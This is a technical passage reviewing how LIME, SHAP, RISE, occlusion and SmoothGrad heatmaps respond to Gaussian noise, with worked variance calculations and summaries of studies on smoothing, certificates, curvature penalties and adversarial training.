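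New superpixels can change the heatmap even if the model behaves exactly as before. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for a toy model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, hiding any part of the shape reduces the output to 0. If the shape lies across p superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p − 1):

| Superpixels that contain part of the shape | Coefficient of each |
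|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |

If noise makes quickshift split one superpixel into two, the heatmap shows the shape in that superpixel as half as important. When researchers ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, the coefficients were close to those their formula predicted.

In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) tested whether fixing part of the segmentation helps. Their tool lets a user outline an object by hand, then automatically divides the areas inside and outside the outline into superpixels. They added Gaussian noise of increasting strength to ten MNIST images and measured the Euclidean distance between heatmaps from LIME and from LIMEcraft. Both methods used k-means clustering instead of quickshift for the automatic segmentation.

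At low noise, LIME and LIMEcraft gave similar results. At high noise, the distances were smaller for LIMEcraft, which kept the outline of the digit fixed. This supports the idea that unstable superpixels make LIME more sensitive to noise, but ten images of digits are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the segmentation from the effect of new random masks.

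### What differs for SHAP, RISE and occlusion

SHAP can use the same superpixels and fill as LIME, as it does in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and noise then affects it in the same four ways. It differs from LIME mainly in how it samples and weights the masks. With few regions, SHAP can evaluate every possible mask instead of sampling. A 4 × 4 grid has 65,536 masks, so an exact calculation takes a lot of computation but is feasible, and it gives the same result on every run.

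RISE needs no superpixels. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), it draws random masks on an 8 × 8 grid and enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives the formula for the heatmap:

heatmap = 1/(N × average mask value) × Σ score(image × maskᵢ) × maskᵢ

RISE multiplies the image by a mask that sets hidden pixels to zero, so the fill is fixed as well. The heatmap can change only if the scores change or new masks are drawn. Because RISE averages scores instead of subtracting them, every pixel's value includes the same large offset. Two RISE heatmaps can have a cosine similarity close to 1 even if their patterns are unrelated. The Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting the mean.

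Occlusion usually uses a fixed patch, a fixed fill and no random sampling, so noise can affect it only through the model's scores. At each position, the heatmap shows the score of the uncovered image minus the score with the patch in place. In a linear model, noise outside the patch changes both scores equally and cancels out, so only the noise under the patch affects the heatmap. In a neural network, covering part of the image changes how the model responds to the rest, so the noise outside the patch doesn't cancel completely.

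### How much LIME varies without any noise

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran LIME five times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They changed only the random masks between runs and used 500 masks per run, half the default number.

| Superpixels | Fill | Spearman correlation between runs | SSIM between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
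| 50 | Grey | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 50 | Generated content | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 150 | Grey | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 150 | Generated content | 0.38 | 0.37 |

With 150 superpixels and a grey fill, a test that compared one clean run with one noisy run would find almost no similarity even if the noise had no effect.

The number of superpixels matters because LIME estimates one coefficient per superpixel from the same number of masked images, however many superpixels there are. The fill matters because a photograph with many grey patches no longer looks like a photograph. The classifier assigned one of three labels, including "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", to about a fifth of a sample of 100,000 grey-masked images. The probability of the original class is often close to zero whichever superpixels are hidden, so LIME's linear model has little variation to fit.

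Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter, a network that fills a hidden region with plausible content. This makes LIME more repeatable but could also make it more sensitive to noise, because the inpainter fills the region based on the noisy pixels around it.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* reports how the choice of regions affects repeatability for scanned documents. With the regions held fixed between runs, the average Spearman correlation was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, and 0.98 for a 4 × 4 grid. A grid also helps in a noise test because it is the same for the clean and noisy images.

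Taking more samples reduces the variation between reruns, but the number needed is hard to derive from theory. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of masks grows. Their bound on the required number contains the factor d⁷ × exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the width of the weighting function, 0.25 by default. For 72 superpixels, this factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁰. They acknowledge that the bound is poor for large d or small ν, so it is better to repeat the runs and measure the variation.

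### Separating the effect of noise from the explainer's sampling

To find out why a LIME heatmap changed, the tester can compare the original clean run with several others that each allow different things to change.

| Image | Superpixels | Fill | Masks | Possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | From clean image | From clean image | New | Sampling |
| Noisy | From clean image | From clean image | Same | Scores |
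| Noisy | From clean image | From noisy image | Same | Scores and fill |
| Noisy | From noisy image | From noisy image | New | All four |

The tester can isolate the effect of the segmentation by explaining the clean image with the superpixels from the noisy one, using enough masks that the results vary little between reruns.

To keep the superpixels the same after adding noise, the tester has to save the clean image's segmentation and reuse it. *GLIME* fixes quickshift's random seed in its experiments, but a fixed seed guarantees the same superpixels only for identical images. Different superpixels may also lead to different masks. If the clean image has 72 superpixels and the noisy one has 75, the same sequence of random numbers produces different masks.

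An invented example shows how much sampling can contribute. Suppose all masked images have equal weight and their scores have a variance of 0.1. A coefficient is then roughly the difference between two averages of 500 scores each, so its sampling variance is 0.1/500 + 0.1/500 = 0.0004. Suppose also that noise alone would typically change the coefficient by 0.01, a variance of 0.0001.

The difference between a clean run and a noisy run includes the sampling error of both runs, so its variance is 0.0001 + 2 × 0.0004 = 0.0009. The typical change is the square root, 0.03, which is three times the real effect of the noise.

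| Test | Variance due to noise | Variance due to sampling | Typical change | Share of variance due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new masks | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.030 | 89% |
| 4,000 new masks | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.017 | 67% |
| 16,000 new masks | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 33% |
| Same 1,000 masks | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.013 | 44% |

The last row uses an assumed correlation of 0.9 between the two runs' sampling errors when they share masks. In this example, sharing masks works almost as well as taking 16 times as many samples and needs no extra computation. Repeating the comparison with several seeds, each shared by the clean and noisy images, is still worthwhile.

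The tester can also subtract rerun variation, but must subtract variances and not typical changes. Two clean runs in the example differ by a variance of 0.0008. Subtracting this from 0.0009 leaves 0.0001, the correct answer. Subtracting the typical changes, 0.030 − 0.028, would give 0.002 instead of 0.01. For whole heatmaps, the same calculation uses average squared distances:

effect of noise = D(clean, noisy) − ½ × [D(clean, clean) + D(noisy, noisy)]

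Each D is the average squared distance between separate runs with new masks. The result can be slightly negative by chance if the effect is small.

For the Pearson correlation, the corresponding correction is a division:

corrected correlation = r(clean, noisy) / √(r(clean, clean) × r(noisy, noisy))

If the correlation is 0.60 between two clean runs, 0.60 between two noisy runs, and 0.54 between a clean and a noisy run, the corrected correlation is 0.90. This estimates how similar the clean and noisy heatmaps would be with unlimited sampling. Someone who runs LIME once on each image still gets a correlation of 0.54, so both numbers are worth reporting.

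*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of variance split to separate differences between models from an explainer's own randomness. For tabular data, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures a "seed-noise floor" for LIME and compares it with the effect of changing the input's format. Published noise tests on images rarely include this comparison.

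For a single image, a simpler check is to run LIME 20 times on the clean image and 20 times on the noisy one, then count how often each superpixel is among the five with the highest coefficients, which are usually the only ones LIME displays. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) uses a similar count to show LIME's sampling variation on tabular data. A superpixel that appears in the top five in 19 clean runs and 3 noisy ones has clearly lost importance, but a fall from 11 to 9 could easily be chance.

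### Comparisons with gradient-based explainers

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP and occlusion with four gradient-based explainers on 100 MNIST images. For each image, they searched for the small alteration with the highest Lipschitz ratio, which is the change in the heatmap divided by the change in the image. All seven explainers reacted strongly to small alterations, LIME most of all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's result to its sparse, superpixel-based heatmaps, and conclude that perturbation-based explainers are generally less stable than gradient-based ones.

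This ranking may be unreliable because the ratio can be misleading for an explainer that samples at random, and the paper does not mention fixing the seed. Suppose two LIME runs on the same image differ by 0.2. Rerun variation alone then gives a ratio of 2 for an image alteration of length 0.1, and 200 for one of length 0.001. A search for the highest ratio would therefore favour tiny alterations that have no real effect on the explanation.

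LIME also gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value. If only the coefficient of a 50-pixel superpixel changes, by 0.1, the Euclidean distance between the two heatmaps is 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7. With a pixel-level explainer, 50 separate scores changing by 0.1 each would produce the same distance.

Rerun variation explains only part of these changes. In the example with noise on a single digit, occlusion changed as much as LIME, although it uses no random masks. On a made-up dataset with two input values, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network, so the model must have contributed to that difference.

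Results on tabular data agree with the MNIST comparison. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), LIME and SHAP had much lower average robustness scores than DeepLIFT on the same neural network, and the researchers left both out of their main analysis. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates the stability of explanations to the model's uncertainty, and finds a slightly weaker link for LIME when the inputs are deliberately changed. It suggests that LIME's internal sampling noise probably obscures part of the link.

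Recent image studies do not settle the question. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) average their LIME scores over Gaussian noise and four other kinds of change, so the scores don't isolate the effect of noise. A brief search found no image study from 2025 or 2026 that plots results for LIME, SHAP, RISE or occlusion against the noise level and also measures how much the heatmaps vary between reruns.

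### When LIME and SmoothGrad give the same answer

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that one form of LIME is equivalent to SmoothGrad. Their version, C-LIME, does not hide anything. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, records the model's scores and fits a linear model to them. SmoothGrad makes the same kind of noisy copies but averages their gradients. With unlimited samples and the same sigma, both give

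cov(a, g(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input, g(a) is its score and cov is the covariance of the score with each input value. For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for a regression slope. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which states that the covariance equals σ² times the average gradient. With g(x) = x², for example, the covariance is 2xσ², so both methods return 2x.

The researchers also prove that the explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They give this multiple as G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient of the score, so doubling σ halves it. The function g(x) = |x| shows why the multiple shrinks as σ grows. Its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, but the average gradient over noisy copies of x rises smoothly, with a maximum slope of about 0.8/σ. Since G is 1 here, the published limit would be 0.5/σ, so the constant appears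 to be too small, but the dependence on σ is right.

The theorem does not cover LIME on superpixels, for several reasons:

- Image LIME switches whole regions on and off instead of adding Gaussian noise to pixel values.
- It gives masked images different weights and penalises large coefficients, while C-LIME does neither.
- Its superpixels depend on the image and can change abruptly, whereas C-LIME always uses the same input values.

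Applying C-LIME directly to pixels would avoid the superpixels but require a huge number of noisy copies. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and an ordinary regression needs at least that many copies to determine all the slopes.

The experiments used one synthetic and two tabular datasets, with at most 15 input values. C-LIME and SmoothGrad gave nearly the same explanations with about 100 samples. SmoothGrad became stable with about 200, while C-LIME needed more. Both needed fewer samples to become stable when sigma was smaller, because wider sampling makes each estimate less precise. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the result with unlimited sampling.

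### Smoother models and their limits

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, link the stability of SHAP, RISE and occlusion-type explainers to the smoothness of the model. The argument is easiest to follow for occlusion. Suppose the model's score changes by at most L times the distance between two images, and that this also holds for masked images. An importance score is the difference between the score of the full image and the score with one region hidden. Noise e can change each of these by at most L‖e‖, so it can change the importance by at most 2L‖e‖. For d regions, the whole heatmap therefore changes by at most

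2√d × L × ‖e‖

The same limit holds for SHAP, because its values are weighted averages of such differences. RISE averages scores without subtracting them, so its limit is half as large. Khan and colleagues also prove a version of the limit for SHAP and occlusion-type explainers when the model is smooth only for most pairs of nearby inputs. Their proof for RISE requires smoothness for every such pair.

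These worst-case limits don't predict which explainer is most stable. RISE has the tightest limit, but it was consistently the least stable of the three explainers tested, possibly because a general rise in the model's scores raises every value in a RISE heatmap, while subtraction removes most of that rise from the other explainers' heatmaps. The datasets included MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the models were simple networks, linear classifiers and support vector machines, not convolutional networks.

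The proofs also assume fixed regions, a fixed fill and no sampling error. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME for tabular data can break the guarantee even if the model is smooth, because it sorts each input value into a bin. Two almost identical inputs can fall into different bins and get completely different explanations. Superpixels cause a similar problem in images.

A smoother model does not necessarily make LIME more repeatable. *SAM* (2020), a study of how explainers depend on their settings, found that classifiers that resist small pixel changes did not consistently give more stable LIME heatmaps than ordinary classifiers when the random seed or the number of samples changed. The study's explanation is that the resistant classifiers tolerate small pixel changes but not the removal of whole superpixels.

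### Occlusion on electrical signals

The clearest measurements of occlusion under Gaussian noise come from electrical signals rather than images. Chen and colleagues trained five small convolutional networks to recognise 15 kinds of disturbance in a voltage waveform. They covered 60 of each waveform's 640 values at a time, then averaged the five networks' occlusion heatmaps. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the noisy and clean heatmaps for 7,214 waveforms.

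| Change to the signal | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 30 dB | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise, 20 dB | 0.14 |
| Amplitude raised by 5% | 0.70 |
| Amplitude lowered by 5% | 0.72 |

If these decibels are ordinary signal-to-noise ratios, a sine wave that runs from −1 to 1 gets noise with a sigma of about 0.022 at 30 dB and 0.071 at 20 dB. Dividing by the range of 2 gives noise levels of about 0.011 and 0.035. The correlation at 30 dB is therefore low even though the noise is fairly weak, the explainer uses no superpixels or random masks, and the heatmap is an average over five networks. This is probably because covering a tenth of the waveform often barely changes the predicted probability, so the clean heatmap consists mostly of small differences that noise can easily outweigh.

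The same could happen with photographs if the patch is small and the model is very confident. Using a larger patch, or the class score before softmax instead of the probability, might make the heatmap more stable. The waveform figures don't apply to images. They also combine waveforms that kept their predicted class with those that didn't, so changed predictions may explain part of the drop.

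## How smoothing and training change the result

The result of a noise test depends partly on how much the explainer smooths its heatmaps and how the model was trained. Changing either can raise the similarity score a lot in the same test.

### SmoothGrad's settings

SmoothGrad averages the gradient heatmaps of noisy copies of an image. Smilkov and colleagues recommend smoothing noise with a sigma of 10–20% of the image's value range, and noticed little change in the heatmaps beyond 50 copies. They judged both settings by eye, using the Inception v3 network and ImageNet photographs, because they knew of no accepted way to score a heatmap. The best noise level varied from image to image. Their settings are a reasonable starting point for a readable picture but may not suit another network.

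A heatmap that looks settled at 50 copies can still differ a lot between runs. Let ρ be the correlation between the signed heatmaps of two single noisy copies. If the copies are independent, two SmoothGrad runs with n copies each have a correlation of about

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| ρ | 50 copies | 200 copies | 800 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

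At smoothing noise of 10–20%, ρ may well be small. The tester can measure it on a few images and then choose the number of copies, n. With too few copies, SmoothGrad can score below the plain gradient when the test noise is very faint, because the plain gradient's heatmap doesn't change between reruns on the same input.

### Why wider smoothing raises the score

Smoothing noise is usually several times as strong as test noise, which makes some of SmoothGrad's stability automatic. Suppose the slope for one pixel jumps by J at a flat boundary, and the clean image lies right on that boundary. The plain gradient changes by the full J whenever test noise pushes the image to the other side. SmoothGrad averages over copies on both sides, so test noise only changes the share of copies on each side. If the test noise has standard deviation σₜ and the smoothing noise σₛ, a typical draw changes the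 average slope by about

0.4 × J × σₜ/σₛ

With test noise of 0.025 and smoothing noise of 0.15, this is 7% of the jump. Doubling the smoothing noise halves it to 3%.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so a network with random weights would benefit too. But SmoothGrad averages out only variation that is narrow compared with σₛ. If the slopes differ over larger distances, the SmoothGrad heatmap still changes.

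A tester can run the same noise test on a copy of the network with random weights to see how much of a high score comes from smoothing alone. If SmoothGrad scores 0.92 on the trained network and 0.90 on the random one, the 0.92 is weak evidence that the trained network's heatmaps are stable for any reason other than smoothing. Published SmoothGrad scores should include σₛ and n, since a larger value of either can raise the score.

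### Stability when someone retrains the model

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study a different kind of stability, namely how much the heatmap of an unchanged image differs between models trained on different samples of the same kind of data. In one demonstration, they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and made a heatmap of the same test image with each. The two SmoothGrad heatmaps were more alike than the two plain gradient heatmaps, but also differed considerably from them.

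An earlier version of the work, Ye and Farnia's *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (2024), gives bounds for both effects:

- The bound on the change after replacing one training example is proportional to (1/σ)^(1/(1 + βc)). Here β limits how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and c sets the learning rate.
- The bound on the distance between the smoothed and the plain heatmap is proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input values.

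The 1/σ improvement that the introduction gives for the first effect is exact only if βc is zero. If βc is 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29% instead of 50%. Both results are upper bounds, so the actual changes may not follow the same curves. Experiments with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet support the general trade-off.

A heatmap that is stable under input noise can still change when the model is retrained, and the reverse is also possible. A linear model's gradient gets a perfect score in any noise test, but retraining can change the model's weights and therefore its heatmap. Retraining might reproduce a sharply curved model almost exactly, so its heatmaps would stay nearly the same but still be unstable under noise. Ye and Farnia say that their kind of stability does not imply robustness to changes designed to alter the heatmap.

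They suggest that someone debugging a misclassification should prioritize fidelity, while a scientist looking for patterns that hold beyond one trained model should prefer stability. Fidelity here means closeness to the plain gradient, which is only one standard. An average slope can predict the effect of a large change to the image better than the slope at a single point.

### Each smoothing level shows a different part of the model

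Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the effect of σ in terms of frequency. Here, frequency means how rapidly the score goes up and down as a pixel's value changes, not fine detail in the picture.

Taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. The slope of A sin(kx) is Ak cos(kx), so a ripple that hardly affects the score can have a steep slope if k is large. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over Gaussian noise, which multiplies this slope by exp(−k²σ²/2) and so weakens fast ripples the most. Together, the two effects favor a middle band of frequencies, and for waves of equal height the response is strongest at k = 1/σ, a wavelength of about six times σ.

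Two pixels can therefore swap ranks as σ changes. Take the score

g(a, b) = 0.05 sin(100a) + 0.5 sin(4b)

at a = b = 0. Pixel a causes a fast ripple, and pixel b a slow wave ten times as high. The last two columns show a variant that squares each slope before averaging.

| Smoothing sigma | Average slope, a | Average slope, b | Average squared slope, a | Average squared slope, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
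| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 14 | 4.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

With ordinary SmoothGrad, pixel a is more important than pixel b when σ is 0.01, but less important when σ is 0.02. Neither heatmap is wrong, because the first shows the effect of very small changes to the pixels and the second shows the effect of somewhat larger ones.

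Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer the squared variant because slopes of opposite sign cannot cancel, and they argue that it also shows a different band at each σ. Their formula implies that the squared score of a fast ripple should fall towards zero as σ rises, but for pixel a it levels off at half its original value. The formula therefore seems wrong for squared slopes, although the band explanation holds for ordinary SmoothGrad. Their squared heatmaps of real photographs do change with σ, possibly because a network responds differently to very noisy images.

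They also propose a rule for choosing σ, based on the cosine similarity between the classifier's frequencies and the band that each σ lets through:

1. Compute the squared heatmap at many values of σ.
2. Add up the scores in each heatmap.
3. Multiply each total by σ^(5/2), which corrects for the size of the filter.
4. Choose the σ with the largest result.

The rule can set σ for a whole dataset, one image or one pixel. "Optimal" means only that the heatmap captures the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. The doubt about the formula applies here too. In the two-pixel example, the totals level off while σ^(5/2) keeps growing, so the rule would give the largest σ available. A real network gives a maximum only if its slopes shrink quickly enough at high noise.

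A σ of 1 stands for a cutoff that Mehrpanah and colleagues found by adding noise until the classifier's uncertainty stopped rising. When they apply the rule, they also fade the image out as the noise gets stronger. The optimal σ of 0.5 that they report for one example image therefore does not mean noise of 50% of the pixel range.

The same paper also proposes SpectralLens, which avoids choosing a σ by averaging the squared heatmaps over all values from 0 to 1. It evaluates both methods by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how well the classifier still performs, with lower performance indicating a better heatmap.

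| Method | Deletion score, ResNet-50 | Deletion score, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, usual σ | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, optimal σ | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The optimal σ improved the deletion score on the transformer but worsened it on ResNet-50. Deletion scores measure whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model, so they don't show that either method is more stable under test noise.

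Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Adding independent noise to each pixel does not account for what real images look like, and computing gradients at many noise levels takes a lot of computation, with about 256 samples per image on average. Frequencies are not comparable between images, since a high-frequency region in one may correspond to a low-frequency region in another. The theory relies on a strong assumption about how the network responds to noise, which is most plausible close to the original image, but averaging up to the cutoff goes well beyond that range.

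### What a certificate for a pixel guarantees

Random smoothing can also produce a guarantee, called a certificate, for individual pixels. It works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pixel is among the top 10% of the heatmap. The tester adds smoothing noise to many copies of the image, computes a heatmap for each, and records the share p of copies in which the pixel makes the top 10%. If p is above one half, the majority answer stays "yes" for every change to the image whose length is below

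σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The worst case is a flat boundary between "yes" and "no". A change of exactly this length, straight towards the boundary, would reduce p to one half.

With a σ of 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers any change of length up to 0.58, whether deliberate or random. This is short compared with ordinary test noise. On a 224 × 224 colour image, Gaussian noise of length 0.58 has a noise level of 0.0015, while noise at a level of 0.025 has a length of 9.7. The pixel may well stay in the top 10% at the higher level, since random noise rarely points in the worst direction, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

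The tester also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Suppose a pixel makes the top 10% in all 100 copies. To be 99.9% confident about every pixel in a 224 × 224 heatmap at once, the tester can assume only that p is at least 0.84, which reduces the guaranteed length to 0.25. If the pixel made the top 10% in all of 1,000 copies, the guaranteed length would be 0.53.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the heatmap of a single image. It does not cover a pixel's exact score or its rank within the top 10%, and pixels with p close to one half get no useful certificate. The predicted label could also change within the guaranteed distance, unless the tester certifies the label separately. A certificate also does not show that the explanation is right, since an explainer that returns the same heatmap for every image would get one for every pixel.

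### Training for lower curvature

Smoothing changes the explainer, but it is also possible to train a network whose gradients change less. Dombrowski and colleagues combined three measures, all of which aim to reduce the Hessian norm:

- **Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.
- **Softplus** replaces each ReLU with the smooth function (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(βz)), whose curvature is at most β/4. They used β = 10.
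- **A curvature penalty** adds ζ times the squared Hessian norm of each training image to the training loss.

The table shows how accuracy and the average correlation of gradient heatmaps changed on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.025. From the third row down, each row adds to or strengthens the measures in the row above.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stabilising measures | 85.8% | 0.32 | |
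| Weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 | |
| Weight decay and Softplus | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| Curvature penalty, ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |
| Curvature penalty, ζ = 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| Curvature penalty, ζ = 10⁻² | 82.7% | 0.90 | 0.41 |

With a ζ of 10⁻⁶, the network is 0.6 points less accurate than the same network without a curvature penalty, but 2.5 points more accurate than the one without stabilising measures, because weight decay improves accuracy. Increasing ζ to 10⁻⁴ lowers accuracy by another 1.7 points and raises the correlation to 0.88. Beyond that, accuracy falls much faster than stability improves.

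Lowering the Hessian norm does not always raise the correlation proportionally. Without weight decay, the Softplus network has a Hessian norm of 504 and a correlation of 0.34. Weight decay reduces the norm by more than 80% but raises the correlation only to 0.49. This is probably because weight decay also shrinks the gradient, and the change in a heatmap's pattern depends on the ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient's size. The curvature penalty leaves the weights almost the same size, so it may reduce curvature with less effect on the gradient.

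With a ζ of 10⁻⁶, the other explainers improved too, reaching correlations of 0.76 for gradient times input, 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, 0.94 for guided backpropagation and 0.98 for LRP. The gap between the plain gradient and LRP narrowed from 0.59 to 0.25, so comparing explainers on an ordinary network may greatly overstate how much they differ on a smoother one. Softplus and the curvature penalty helped less when the researchers turned random pixels black or white, perhaps because these changes move the image too far for the curvature near it to matter.

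Retraining produces a different model, so it cannot make the heatmaps of an existing model more reliable. Dombrowski and colleagues mention earlier work that used Softplus only to compute the heatmap. This does not change the predictions, but the heatmap describes a slightly different network from the one that made them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to keep a network's predictions correct when an image is deliberately altered. Each training step finds a small change to the image that increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. *SAM* compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. When the smoothing noise changed from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, SmoothGrad heatmaps changed less for the adversarially trained networks. For GoogLeNet, adversarial training made the average Spearman correlation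 2.5 times as high. This is probably because adversarially trained networks have fewer rapid fluctuations for smoothing to remove.

Adversarial training also made the plain gradient much more stable under test noise, apparently with a sigma of 0.1. The average Spearman correlation was about 36 times as high as for ordinary networks, whose average must have been below 0.03 because a correlation cannot exceed 1. But adversarial training lowered accuracy from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet and from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50.

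Smoothing can hide this difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. As the number of SmoothGrad copies increased, the ordinary ResNet-50's heatmaps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the adversarially trained network's plain gradient heatmaps. Someone who sees only the smoothed heatmaps might wrongly conclude that the ordinary network is robust.

Bhusal and colleagues found in 2026 that adversarial training may have a drawback. For the plain gradient, it raised the SSIM between clean and noisy heatmaps on all three of their datasets, but relative output stability (where lower is better) got worse.

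| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Output stability, ordinary | Output stability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 2.74 | 2.88 |

Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the class scores barely change. However, relative output stability divides by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training is meant to reduce that change, so the metric can get worse even while the heatmap becomes more stable. Adversarial training also concentrates importance on fewer pixels, and the many pixels left close to zero can inflate the metric.

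To counter the drawback, the researchers blurred the feature maps after an early layer of the network during adversarial training. This raised SSIM further and improved output stability on all three datasets, most of all on Fashion-MNIST, where the value fell to 11.77. For the plain gradient, all three values were still slightly worse than with ordinary training. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper reports both 4.36 and 4.16 for what appears to be the same network. Ordinary training scored 4.25, which lies between the two, so it is unclear whether blurring fully removed the drawback there.

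In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58% found the heatmaps from the blurred networks easiest to understand, compared with 27% for adversarial training alone and 15% for ordinary training. The students did not compare clean and noisy versions, so the survey does not measure how stable the heatmaps are.
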